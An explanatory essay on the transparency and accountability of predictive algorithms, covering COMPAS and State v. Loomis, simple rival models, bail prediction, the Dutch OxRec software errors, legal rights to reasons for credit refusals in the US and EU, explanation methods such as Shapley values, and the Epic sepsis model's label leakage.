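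Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not test the score's accuracy because Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described groups of people instead of him, and that it took his sex into account. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check his own answers and the public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence and would have imposed the same one without the score.

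The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also give reasons for the sentence that don't depend on the score. But the court allowed them to use the score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, so it seems bound to affect who goes there.

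Sentencing reports that include a COMPAS score must warn the judge in writing that the company has not disclosed how it weighs the factors, that the scores are based on group data, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin. They must also note that some studies had raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders as too risky. These warnings give a judge reason to be careful but little idea of what to do, because a judge who learns that a score may be too high still doesn't know whether it is too high for this defendant, or by how much.

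Checking your own answers is also of limited use if you don't know the weights. Rebecca Wexler's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation whom the parole board turned down after a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez found that an official had answered one question wrongly, but he couldn't recalculate the score to show how much the mistake mattered. Because of the secrecy, defendants also couldn't find out whether the software applied the company's formula correctly, or whether the formula made sense for people like them.

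### Two facts instead of 137

Although the COMPAS formula was secret, researchers could compare its scores with later arrests. The news organisation ProPublica did this with scores from Broward County, Florida, which it had obtained through a public records request. Its 2016 article *Machine Bias* began a dispute over conflicting measures of fairness. The data also allowed others to examine what the formula added.

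Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, used records of 7,214 defendants, about 45% of whom were arrested again within two years. Predicting that nobody would be arrested would therefore be right about 55% of the time. COMPAS was right 65.4% of the time when they counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. They then fitted a logistic regression with just two facts:

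ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × number of previous convictions,

where p is the probability of a new arrest. They fitted it repeatedly on 80% of the defendants and tested it on the rest. It was right 66.8% of the time. A version with seven facts did no better, at 66.6%, and neither did a more flexible method with the same seven, at 65.2%.

They also asked members of the public to predict reoffending from short descriptions of 1,000 of these defendants. The majority vote was right 67.0% of the time, against 65.2% for COMPAS on the same defendants. This result is less secure than the one about simple models, because the participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and found that people did worse than the algorithms without this feedback.

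Equivant replied to Dressel and Farid that its risk score used only six inputs, and that most of the 137 items were used to identify a person's needs. If so, Dressel and Farid compared a two-input model with a six-input one, which makes the models' similar accuracy less surprising. But courts had been using the tool for well over a decade, and outsiders still had to rely on the company to tell them how many inputs it used.

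The rule list that Rudin offered as a rival to COMPAS comes from a program called CORELS. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. The program looks for the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the penalty for an extra rule. If λ is 0.005, a rule earns its place only by correcting at least five more predictions per 1,000. The program discards whole families of lists once it can prove that none of them will beat the best list found so far, so it ends with a proof that no better list exists for the candidate conditions it was given. On the Broward County data it found this one:

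1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In cross-validation, lists of this kind were right about 66.5% of the time and COMPAS about 66%, a difference too small to matter. All these methods are right about two-thirds of the time, which suggests that a better formula could extract little more from the data. The data come from a single county, though.

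The list is also easy to challenge. Its first rule flags every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no previous offences. A defendant could argue that this is unfair, and a court would have to answer. COMPAS may treat young men in much the same way, but a defendant who suspects this can't point to a rule that does so.

### What better predictions might do for bail

None of this shows that judges would do better without a score. The strongest evidence for relying on predictions comes from a different decision, whether to jail a defendant before trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied about 758,000 release decisions made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. Judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released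 missed a court date.

Kleinberg and colleagues combined many decision trees into a model that predicts missed court dates from the current charge, criminal record and age. The model was no easier to read than the boosted trees in the pneumonia study. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court. The researchers estimated that by ranking defendants by predicted risk, the city could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates.

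These estimates have a problem similar to the one in the pneumonia records. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released. A judge may have jailed someone because of courtroom behaviour that the data don't show, so jailed defendants may be riskier than released ones with the same charge, criminal record and age.

The first answer to this uses differences between judges. New York assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 15 of them miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100 and 12 miss court. The model then chooses ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If six of those ten had missed court, nine of the remaining 80 did, three fewer than under the strict judge. This comparison requires no guesses about how jailed people would have behaved, because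 the lenient judge released everyone the model chose from. In the New York data, the model was much better than the stricter judges at choosing which additional people to jail.

This method can only test policies that jail more people than the lenient judges did. To estimate what would happen if the city released people whom judges had jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in the missing outcomes. They first assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded facts, then repeated the calculation assuming that jailed defendants were increasingly risky. The gains shrank but did not disappear. Because the 41.9% figure depends on these assumptions, it is less certain than the finding that the model ranks released defendants better than judges do.

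Kleinberg and colleagues also warn that judges may pursue aims that the target omits, a problem they call omitted-payoff bias. A judge who jails a man likely to come to court but also likely to hurt someone looks mistaken if you count only missed court dates. The researchers could check some of these other aims. Their rule also reduced re-arrests, including for violent crimes, and they could design versions that jailed no larger a share of minority defendants than judges did. They couldn't check aims that left no trace in the records, such as letting a parent keep a job. New York's law reduced this problem by giving judges only one lawful aim. Sentencing judges have several, so evidence from bail decisions can't be assumed to apply to a case like Loomis's.

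The gains are also simulated, and judges would have to follow the model to achieve them. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges in Kentucky often did not follow a risk score, which a 2011 law required them to consider and which was simpler than the New York model. Releases rose only a little, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. A good prediction may still be useful, but the New York estimate is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

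### OxRec and its published formula

Three organisations make up the Dutch probation service. They advise prosecutors, courts and prisons on matters such as early release, treatment and location bans. From 2018, staff had to complete OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, whenever they gave such advice, and they used it about 44,000 times a year. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined this practice in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report dated January 2026 and released on 12 February.

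OxRec uses 13 facts, including age, sex, previous violence, employment and drug misuse, to estimate the chance of any new offence, and of a violent one, within one and two years. It labels a two-year risk of general reoffending as low if it is below 30% and high if it is 50% or more. For violent reoffending, the limits are 10% and 30%.

The developers fitted the model on 37,100 Swedish prisoners with a method called Cox regression. In general, such a model has the form

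risk = 1 − S^exp(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …),

where each x is a fact about the person, each w is its weight, and S is the share of people who would not reoffend if all the terms were zero. A positive weight raises the risk and a negative one lowers it. Anyone who has the weights and a person's answers can do the calculation, and the developers published both the weights and the formulas in a scientific journal.

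### Three mistakes in the software

The inspectorate compared the software with the published formulas and found three faults that had been there since 2018. The most serious was that the probation service had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, so the software underestimated the risk for prisoners and overestimated it for everyone else.

The software also wrongly classified people who had spent less than six months in detention as non-prisoners. Because the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners were swapped, these people got the prisoners' formula, which was the right one for them. Correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong one.

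The third fault was that the general reoffending score gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. In a Cox model, the correct weight would raise a risk of 30% to about 47%, and the wrong one would raise it to about 45%. The mistake therefore somewhat understated the risk for drug users, though a difference of two percentage points would rarely change the label.

The Dutch version also left out two factors that the original model used. One was migration background, because using it would have been direct discrimination. The developers gave everyone 30.75% of its weight, matching the share of the Swedish prisoners who had such a background, instead of refitting the model without it. The other was severe mental illness, such as psychosis, which the Dutch data did not record. The software treated everyone as if they had no such illness, so it underestimated the risk for people who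 did.

To measure the combined effect, the inspectorate calculated each risk twice for all of the roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of answers, once as the developers intended and once as the software did it.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low | 75% of combinations | 58% of combinations |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
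| Label too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Label too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The general score did much worse because the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners differ more for general than for violent reoffending. The inspectorate found 97 published court judgments that mentioned an OxRec estimate, and in all of them the estimate was for general reoffending.

The label for general reoffending was thus wrong for about 21% of the combinations. The share of people with a wrong label could be higher or lower, because the simulation counts every combination once, however rare it is among real defendants. The press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), gives a figure of about a quarter of recommendations, which is higher than the report's own figure and treats combinations as if they were cases.

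### The developer's reply

In an email quoted in NL Times's *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, replied that the errors arose when the software was implemented locally, without the developers' involvement. This fits the inspectorate's account of the three software faults, but it doesn't explain the missing facts, because the developers themselves had worked out how to omit them from the Dutch version.

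Fazel also thought the effect was overstated. In a simulation of 100,000 people, the average difference in predicted risk was "approximately 1 percent". It is unclear from the quoted email whether this means one percentage point or 1% of the predicted risk, which would be only 0.4 percentage points for someone at 40%. It is also unclear which score Fazel meant and whether overestimates and underestimates could cancel out in the average.

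The inspectorate's figures give an average error, regardless of direction, of about 5.2 points for general reoffending and 0.9 points for violent reoffending. If errors in opposite directions cancel, the averages fall to about 2.1 and 0.2 points. Fazel's figure would match the inspectorate's almost exactly if it meant percentage points for violent reoffending. For general reoffending, the figures would still differ, perhaps because the two sides simulated different mixes of people. Even if the average error is small, some individual estimates were off by 15 points.

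They also disagree about the data. The inspectorate criticised the service for relying on records of Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, and Fazel answered that the developers had revised the model for the Netherlands. Both have a point. Before the launch, the developers tested OxRec on 15,401 Dutch people, found that it greatly overestimated their risk, and scaled everyone's estimate down by the same factor. This corrected the average estimate, but they kept the Swedish relative weights, so the ranking of people did not change. The AUC was 0.68 in the Dutch data, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The Dutch service also defined 11 of the 13 facts differently. For example, it counted volunteering and caring for one's children as work, whereas the Swedish definition required paid work.

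Fazel thought that omitting severe mental illness had a minimal effect, because no more than 3% of people in comparable samples have such a condition. That is a reasonable point about the average effect, but for the people who do have one, the tool left out a fact that its developers had considered important enough to include.

### Neighbourhood and income

The 13 facts include a score for the person's neighbourhood and their income level. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The probation service answered that OxRec contained no ethnic variables. Members of parliament took up the question, and the responsible minister defended the tool in a written answer in August 2020 (Tweede Kamer, 2020). According to the inspectorate, the minister argued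 that the score reflected socio-economic status, but neither the minister nor the service explained why it could not also stand in for ethnicity.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both the neighbourhood score and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An organisation may use them only under strict conditions, such as showing that they substantially improve the predictions and that there is no reasonable alternative. The service had never compared OxRec with a version that left them out, but it had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the estimates by only 0 to 2% on average. Such a small effect makes the score seem less harmful, but it also weakens the case for including it. The effect of removing income is unknown.

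The developers would have to refit the model without the two facts, not just delete them from the software, because fitting estimates all the weights together. They should have done the same for migration background. The new model might be slightly less accurate.

### What probation officers were told

The service's policy was that OxRec supported the officer's judgement and never replaced it, but an internal training podcast told officers that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. The research that Grove and Meehl reviewed does not support such a sweeping claim, since experts did as well as the formula in almost half the comparisons.

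The podcast also suggested that when OxRec rated someone as low risk but the officer thought the risk was medium, the officer could check whether the percentage was only a point or two below the limit for medium, and adjust their own judgement accordingly. OxRec's errors for general reoffending averaged about five points, so a gap of one or two points meant very little.

Officers saw the estimate just before the software asked for their final judgement, and the inspectorate worried that this would bias their judgement towards it. In 2023 and 2024, officers chose the same category as OxRec in 78% of cases. They might have done so without seeing the estimate, so this figure alone doesn't show that they deferred to it. But some of the five officers the inspectorate interviewed said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment or could settle cases of doubt. Others said that they still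 had to justify their view in full and were free to depart from the score.

The weights were public, but the officers' screens did not show them, so an officer who saw a high estimate could not tell which facts had produced it. The labels could also mislead, because staff do not see the percentages behind them. "High" starts at a risk of 19.6% in STATIC-99R, a tool the service uses for male sex offenders, and at 50% for general reoffending in OxRec.

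### Why nobody noticed

Publication gave outsiders two ways to check OxRec. Van Dijck used one of them, the list of facts, to raise a serious objection within two years of the launch. Nobody was required to act on outside criticism, and the probation service then did nothing to measure or prevent possible discrimination.

The other way was to recalculate the score. The estimated percentage appeared in the report that went to the defendant, the prosecutor and the judge. A lawyer with the 13 answers and the journal article could have worked out the intended figure and found that it differed. At 44,000 uses a year, there would have been about 300,000 chances to do this by the end of 2024. But a lawyer would need a reason to suspect the arithmetic and the skill to redo it, and few would expect an official tool to use the wrong formula. Rodríguez, by contrast, had found an error and had good reason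 to pursue it, but did not have the formula.

The people who ran the software were best placed to check it. Before the launch, they could have entered a few invented cases and compared the results with the published formula. The developers' validation study was no substitute because it tested the formula, not the program that officers would use. The inspectorate found that there were too few software tests to catch the faults, that the algorithms were not regularly validated after 2018, and that no single person or group was responsible for them. Knowledge about the algorithms was scattered across the three organisations.

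Because the formula was published, the inspectorate could compare the program with it line by line and calculate what every combination of answers should have produced. To check COMPAS in the same way, an inspector would first have to get the formula from the company. Even when a formula is published, someone must have the duty, time and expertise to carry out the check.

### The suspension and its aftermath

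The inspectorate warned the service's directors in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). It suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public, and said it had waited because it needed to prepare staff to work without the tool. Officers have since had to rely on their own structured assessment, with measures such as a second reader.

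The government expressed regret about the wrong risk categories but said that nobody could now establish whether they had changed any advice, let alone any sentence. An officer's judgement can't be reconstructed afterwards. Answering further questions on 4 March, the new state secretary, Claudia van Bruggen, said there were no known cases of people wrongly receiving harsher punishment because of the algorithm (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)*, 2026). Since the government had already said that such effects could not be traced, her answer is weak evidence that none occurred.

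Van Bruggen agreed that ignoring facts like neighbourhood and income could make the estimates less realistic. The service would investigate both and remove them only if they led to unjustified distinctions. The government promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026 and intends to bring OxRec back once the service has made all the improvements.

The Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* as "in development". According to the entry, last changed on 16 February 2026, the probation service is repeating the Dutch validation. The ministry has also said the service will verify the entire software implementation before officers use the tool again.

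## Credit scores and the legal right to reasons

Eric Loomis could not find out what had raised his COMPAS score. But US federal law gives people who are refused credit a right to reasons, so an applicant turned down because of a score can learn, at least in outline, what counted against them. European law gives a similar right, and since 2023 courts there have been deciding who must give the explanation and what it must contain.

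### The American rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which prohibits discrimination in lending, requires lenders to tell refused applicants either the reasons for the refusal or that they may ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to the regulation's text as quoted in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* by the trade body America's Credit Unions.

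*Comment for 1002.9*, an official interpretation from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, even if its connection with repayment is unclear. For example, a lender that refuses someone because of the age of their car must give that as a reason. The CFPB thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

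However, a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short.

### Reading reasons off a scorecard

A hypothetical lender adds up points for four facts about each applicant and approves anyone who scores at least 120. One applicant opened their first credit account 14 months ago, owes $2,500 on a card with a $5,000 limit, has never missed a payment and recently applied for one other loan. The applicant scores 100.

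| Fact | Points | Applicant | Average, narrow passes | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest account | Under 2 years: 10; 2 to 7: 30; over 7: 50 | 10 | 36 | 38 |
| Share of credit limit in use | Over 60%: 0; 30% to 60%: 20; under 30%: 40 | 20 | 22 | 34 |
| Missed payments in past two years | Two or more: 0; one: 30; none: 60 | 60 | 46 | 48 |
| Credit applications in past six months | Three or more: 0; one or two: 10; none: 20 | 10 | 16 | 14 |
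| Total | | 100 | 120 | 134 |

The CFPB accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. For this applicant, the largest gap is in the age of the oldest account (26 points), followed by recent applications (6) and the share of credit in use (2). Another way is to compare the applicant with everyone who applied. The age of the oldest account still comes first (28), but the share of credit in use is second (14) and recent applications are third (4).

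A lender that gives two reasons could therefore lawfully send this applicant either of two notices. Even though the scorecard is as readable as a model can be, the reasons depend on a comparison group that the applicant never sees.

### Models without points

A lender that uses boosted trees or a neural network has no scorecard points from which to read the reasons for a decision. In 2022 the CFPB told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* that they must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. In a later circular, it warned them not to tick a reason on its sample form if it wasn't the real one.

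The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day. *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, by the law firm Krieg DeVault, summarises the bureau's position that even lawful guidance should return only if it reduces the burden of compliance. But the withdrawal did not change the act or Regulation B, and neither exempts complex models. Lenders must still give the same reasons, with less official guidance on how to produce them. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has advised consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

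A popular way of producing reasons for a complex model comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among members whose contributions depend on one another. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models by treating the facts about a person as the team and the score as the winnings. The contribution of fact i is

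φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of facts, the sum runs over every set S of facts that excludes i, and v(S) is the score you would expect if you knew only the facts in S. In other words, you reveal the facts one at a time, note how much the expected score moves when fact i appears, and average this over all possible orders.

Suppose a model uses only the age of the oldest account and the share of credit in use, and subtracts extra points from people who do badly on both. The average score is 130, and one applicant scores 100. If you knew only this applicant's account age, you would expect a score of 115; if you knew only the share in use, you would expect 125. Revealing the account age first lowers the expected score by 15 points, and then revealing the share in use lowers it by another 15. In the other order, the share in use lowers it by 5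 and the account age by 25. Averaged over the two orders, account age contributes −20 points and the share in use −10, which together account for the 30 points between this applicant and the average.

For a scorecard that adds up points, the usual version of this calculation gives the applicant's points minus the average, which is the CFPB's comparison with all applicants. For a complex model, the result depends on how "knowing only" some facts is defined. One version fills in the unknown facts at random from other applicants, and can score people who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 25-year-old credit account. Another draws only on applicants who share the known facts. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows that this second version can credit a fact the model never uses, because it is correlated with one the model does use. A lender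 that reported such a fact would give a reason it had not scored, which Regulation B doesn't allow.

LIME, another method, fits a simple weighted sum to the model's output for cases similar to the applicant's. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared several popular methods on data that included German loan records and the COMPAS scores. The methods often differed on which facts mattered most, and sometimes on whether a fact had raised or lowered the score. Data scientists told the researchers that they met such disagreements in their work and mostly settled them by ad hoc rules, such as trusting a favourite method.

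The methods measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. When they do, a lender could choose the one that gives the least embarrassing reason, and the applicant would be unable to tell. An interpretable model such as the pneumonia curves leaves less room for this, though the scorecard shows that some remains.

### True reasons that nobody can act on

Applicants may want reasons so that they can find a mistake in their records, or so that they can get approved next time. Research on the second purpose goes by the name of algorithmic recourse. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, set it out as a search for the cheapest change that reverses the decision:

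minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x).

Here x is the applicant's current record, a is a change to it, f is the model and A(x) is the set of changes the applicant can make. This set can include paying off debt, but not becoming younger or undoing a missed payment.

The scorecard applicant needs 20 more points. Waiting until the recent application is more than six months old would add only 10. Waiting ten months for the account to turn two years old would be enough, and so would repaying just over $1,000, which would bring the share of credit in use below 30%. Which option is better depends on whether the applicant has $1,000 to spare and how urgently they need the loan. But if the lender compared the applicant with applicants who narrowly passed and gave two reasons, the notice would mention the account's age and the recent application. Both reasons would be true,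 but the notice would omit the share of credit in use, and lowering that share is the only change that would get the applicant a loan this month.

A second applicant has an account over seven years old, uses little of their credit and has made no recent applications, but missed two payments last year. Their score is 50 + 40 + 0 + 20 = 110. The missed payments are clearly the reason for the refusal. The applicant already has full marks for everything else, so they can do nothing to get approved except wait until one of the missed payments is more than two years old. The reason is still worth knowing because the payments might belong to someone else with the same name, but it doesn't help an applicant whose record is correct.

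Ustun and colleagues' method can also prove that no such change exists, so a lender could check how many people a model would leave without one before adopting it. Recourse advice assumes that the lender will still be using the same model when the applicant returns, which a notice can't guarantee unless the lender commits to it.

### Whose decision a credit score is

The American duty to give reasons applies whether a person or a program refused the credit, while the European duty applies only to automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person, unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. People subject to such decisions have a right under Article 15 to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

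A legal right to reasons is hard to apply to credit scoring because one company calculates the score and another decides whether to lend. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, concerned a woman in Germany who was refused a loan. She asked SCHUFA, a credit agency, for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and weights secret and said that its customers made the decisions.

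The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient. The CJEU worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not get an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it. The ruling closes this gap in protection, but it also makes this kind of scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

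### What a meaningful explanation contains

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight and sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done enough.

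CK went back to court, where an expert thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert thought the agency should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand, because otherwise they can't effectively contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, but an agency can't refuse to explain a system on the grounds that it is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

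That would give the scorecard applicant more information than the American notice, which lists only "share of credit limit in use". The applicant would learn that they would have passed if they had owed less than $1,500. But the CJEU did not require that the person be able to make the change, so an agency could instead tell the applicant that they would have passed if their account had been ten months older.

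### How national courts have applied the rulings

Some courts have required detailed explanations. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth, 2025) held that an explanation must cover which data affected the score, in what way and with what weight. More of the litigation has been about when a person is entitled to an explanation. The higher regional court in Munich (OLG München, 2025) took the view that a person can't get an injunction against scoring without showing that someone made a decision based largely on the score.

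Austria's supreme administrative court ruled similarly in June 2026 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and in 2021 he asked the credit agency to explain it. A lower court thought it was enough that the score could have been decisive. The supreme administrative court set that judgment aside because the lower court had not established that the company had made any particular decision about him.

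A rejected applicant rarely knows how much a bank relied on a score, so this condition could make the right almost useless. Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed this problem on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. Hesse (2026) reports in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that applicants generally need to show only that a company received their score and made an unfavourable decision around the same time. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive.

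The court nonetheless overturned the four judgments and sent the cases back to Dresden, where the appeal court must decide whether the claimants meet this condition. If they do, SCHUFA did not tell them enough in 2023. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that SCHUFA had sent them tables with their scores, their estimated chances of meeting their obligations, and the types of data used with the associated risk of default. The Dresden court still has to decide what else SCHUFA owes them.

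Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people can now find out how the system works only after it has harmed them. This is a real drawback, since someone about to apply for a mortgage would rather know beforehand. It is limited, though, because anyone may still ask to see the data an agency holds on them and correct mistakes in it. They just can't demand an advance explanation of how the data count toward their score. Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been moving to a new score with twelve criteria, which it promotes as more transparent, and a new German rule on scoring was due to take effect on 20 November.

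### Gaming and trade secrets

Lenders object that people who know the reasons will change their records without becoming more likely to repay. The scorecard allows this. If the first applicant gets a second card with a $5,000 limit, the share of credit in use falls from 50% to 25%. Two recent applications earn the same points as one, so the score rises to 120 even though the applicant still owes $2,500.

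This is partly an argument for a better scorecard. A lender that scored the amount owed would not reward the second card, and an applicant who responds by paying off debt may well be a safer borrower. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that distinguishing real improvement from gaming requires knowing which facts cause the outcome. Lenders often don't know this, so some gaming will remain. The American rule limits gaming by letting lenders name a factor without saying how much it must change, but this also makes the notice less useful to honest applicants. The European suggestion gives more useful information to honest applicants and to those trying to game the score.

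The other objection is that explanations give away trade secrets, since rivals could copy a formula that an agency has invested in. But applicants mostly need information other than the formula, and the CJEU ruled that the formula alone would not count as an explanation. If an agency believes that the required information contains a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

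Loomis had no such procedure. The European arrangement protects secrets from competitors while letting someone check whether the explanation is true. This matters because the favourable information CK received didn't match the assessment that led a phone company to refuse her a contract worth €10 a month. But the procedure is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian judgment in her favour and the CJEU's ruling on what the agency had to tell her.

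## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

An alert about a hospital patient is useful for a few hours at most, and only if a nurse or doctor has time to act on it, whereas people refused credit can use an explanation to contest the decision months or even years later.

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Patients do better when doctors start treatment early, but early signs of sepsis, such as fever and a fast pulse, are also common in patients without it. Many hospitals therefore run software that searches electronic records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff.

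The Epic Sepsis Model may be the most widely used program of this kind. Its maker, Epic Systems, also supplies the record software. Epic released one version in 2018 and a second in 2022. Both give each patient a new score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes and alert staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

### The 2021 test in Michigan

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, including 2,552 with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases (1,709). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Even if staff looked only at the first alert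 for each patient, they would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

The figures look worse if you count only the cases in which an alert could have sped up treatment. The model caught 843 sepsis cases, but 660 of those patients got timely antibiotics. The other 183 did not, which is one for every 38 flagged stays.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 patients in total and reported an AUC of 0.65, so the Michigan result was not an outlier.

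### Predicting what doctors already suspected

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Epic's target was therefore sepsis that doctors had recognised, dated to when they recognised it. Without calling Epic's analysis wrong, Singh said that the two groups had defined sepsis differently and that Epic's definition was less useful to hospitals and patients.

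Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, which can lead to what researchers call label leakage. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's next score, and the patient later counts as a sepsis case. If a test includes scores from that afternoon, the model appears to have predicted sepsis that the doctor already suspected.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, evaluated version 1 three times on the same 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, changing only which of its scores they counted. Their signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis).

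| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, the first sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria, so even the middle row includes many scores calculated after a doctor had begun to act.

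Part of the last drop occurred because prediction is harder with less data, not because of leakage. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Under the same restriction, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. This suggests that more than half of the Epic model's loss would have happened without leakage.

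### The second version

Epic built version 2 from boosted trees and trained it on Sepsis-3, a research definition of sepsis. Hospitals can retrain the model on their own patients' data. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

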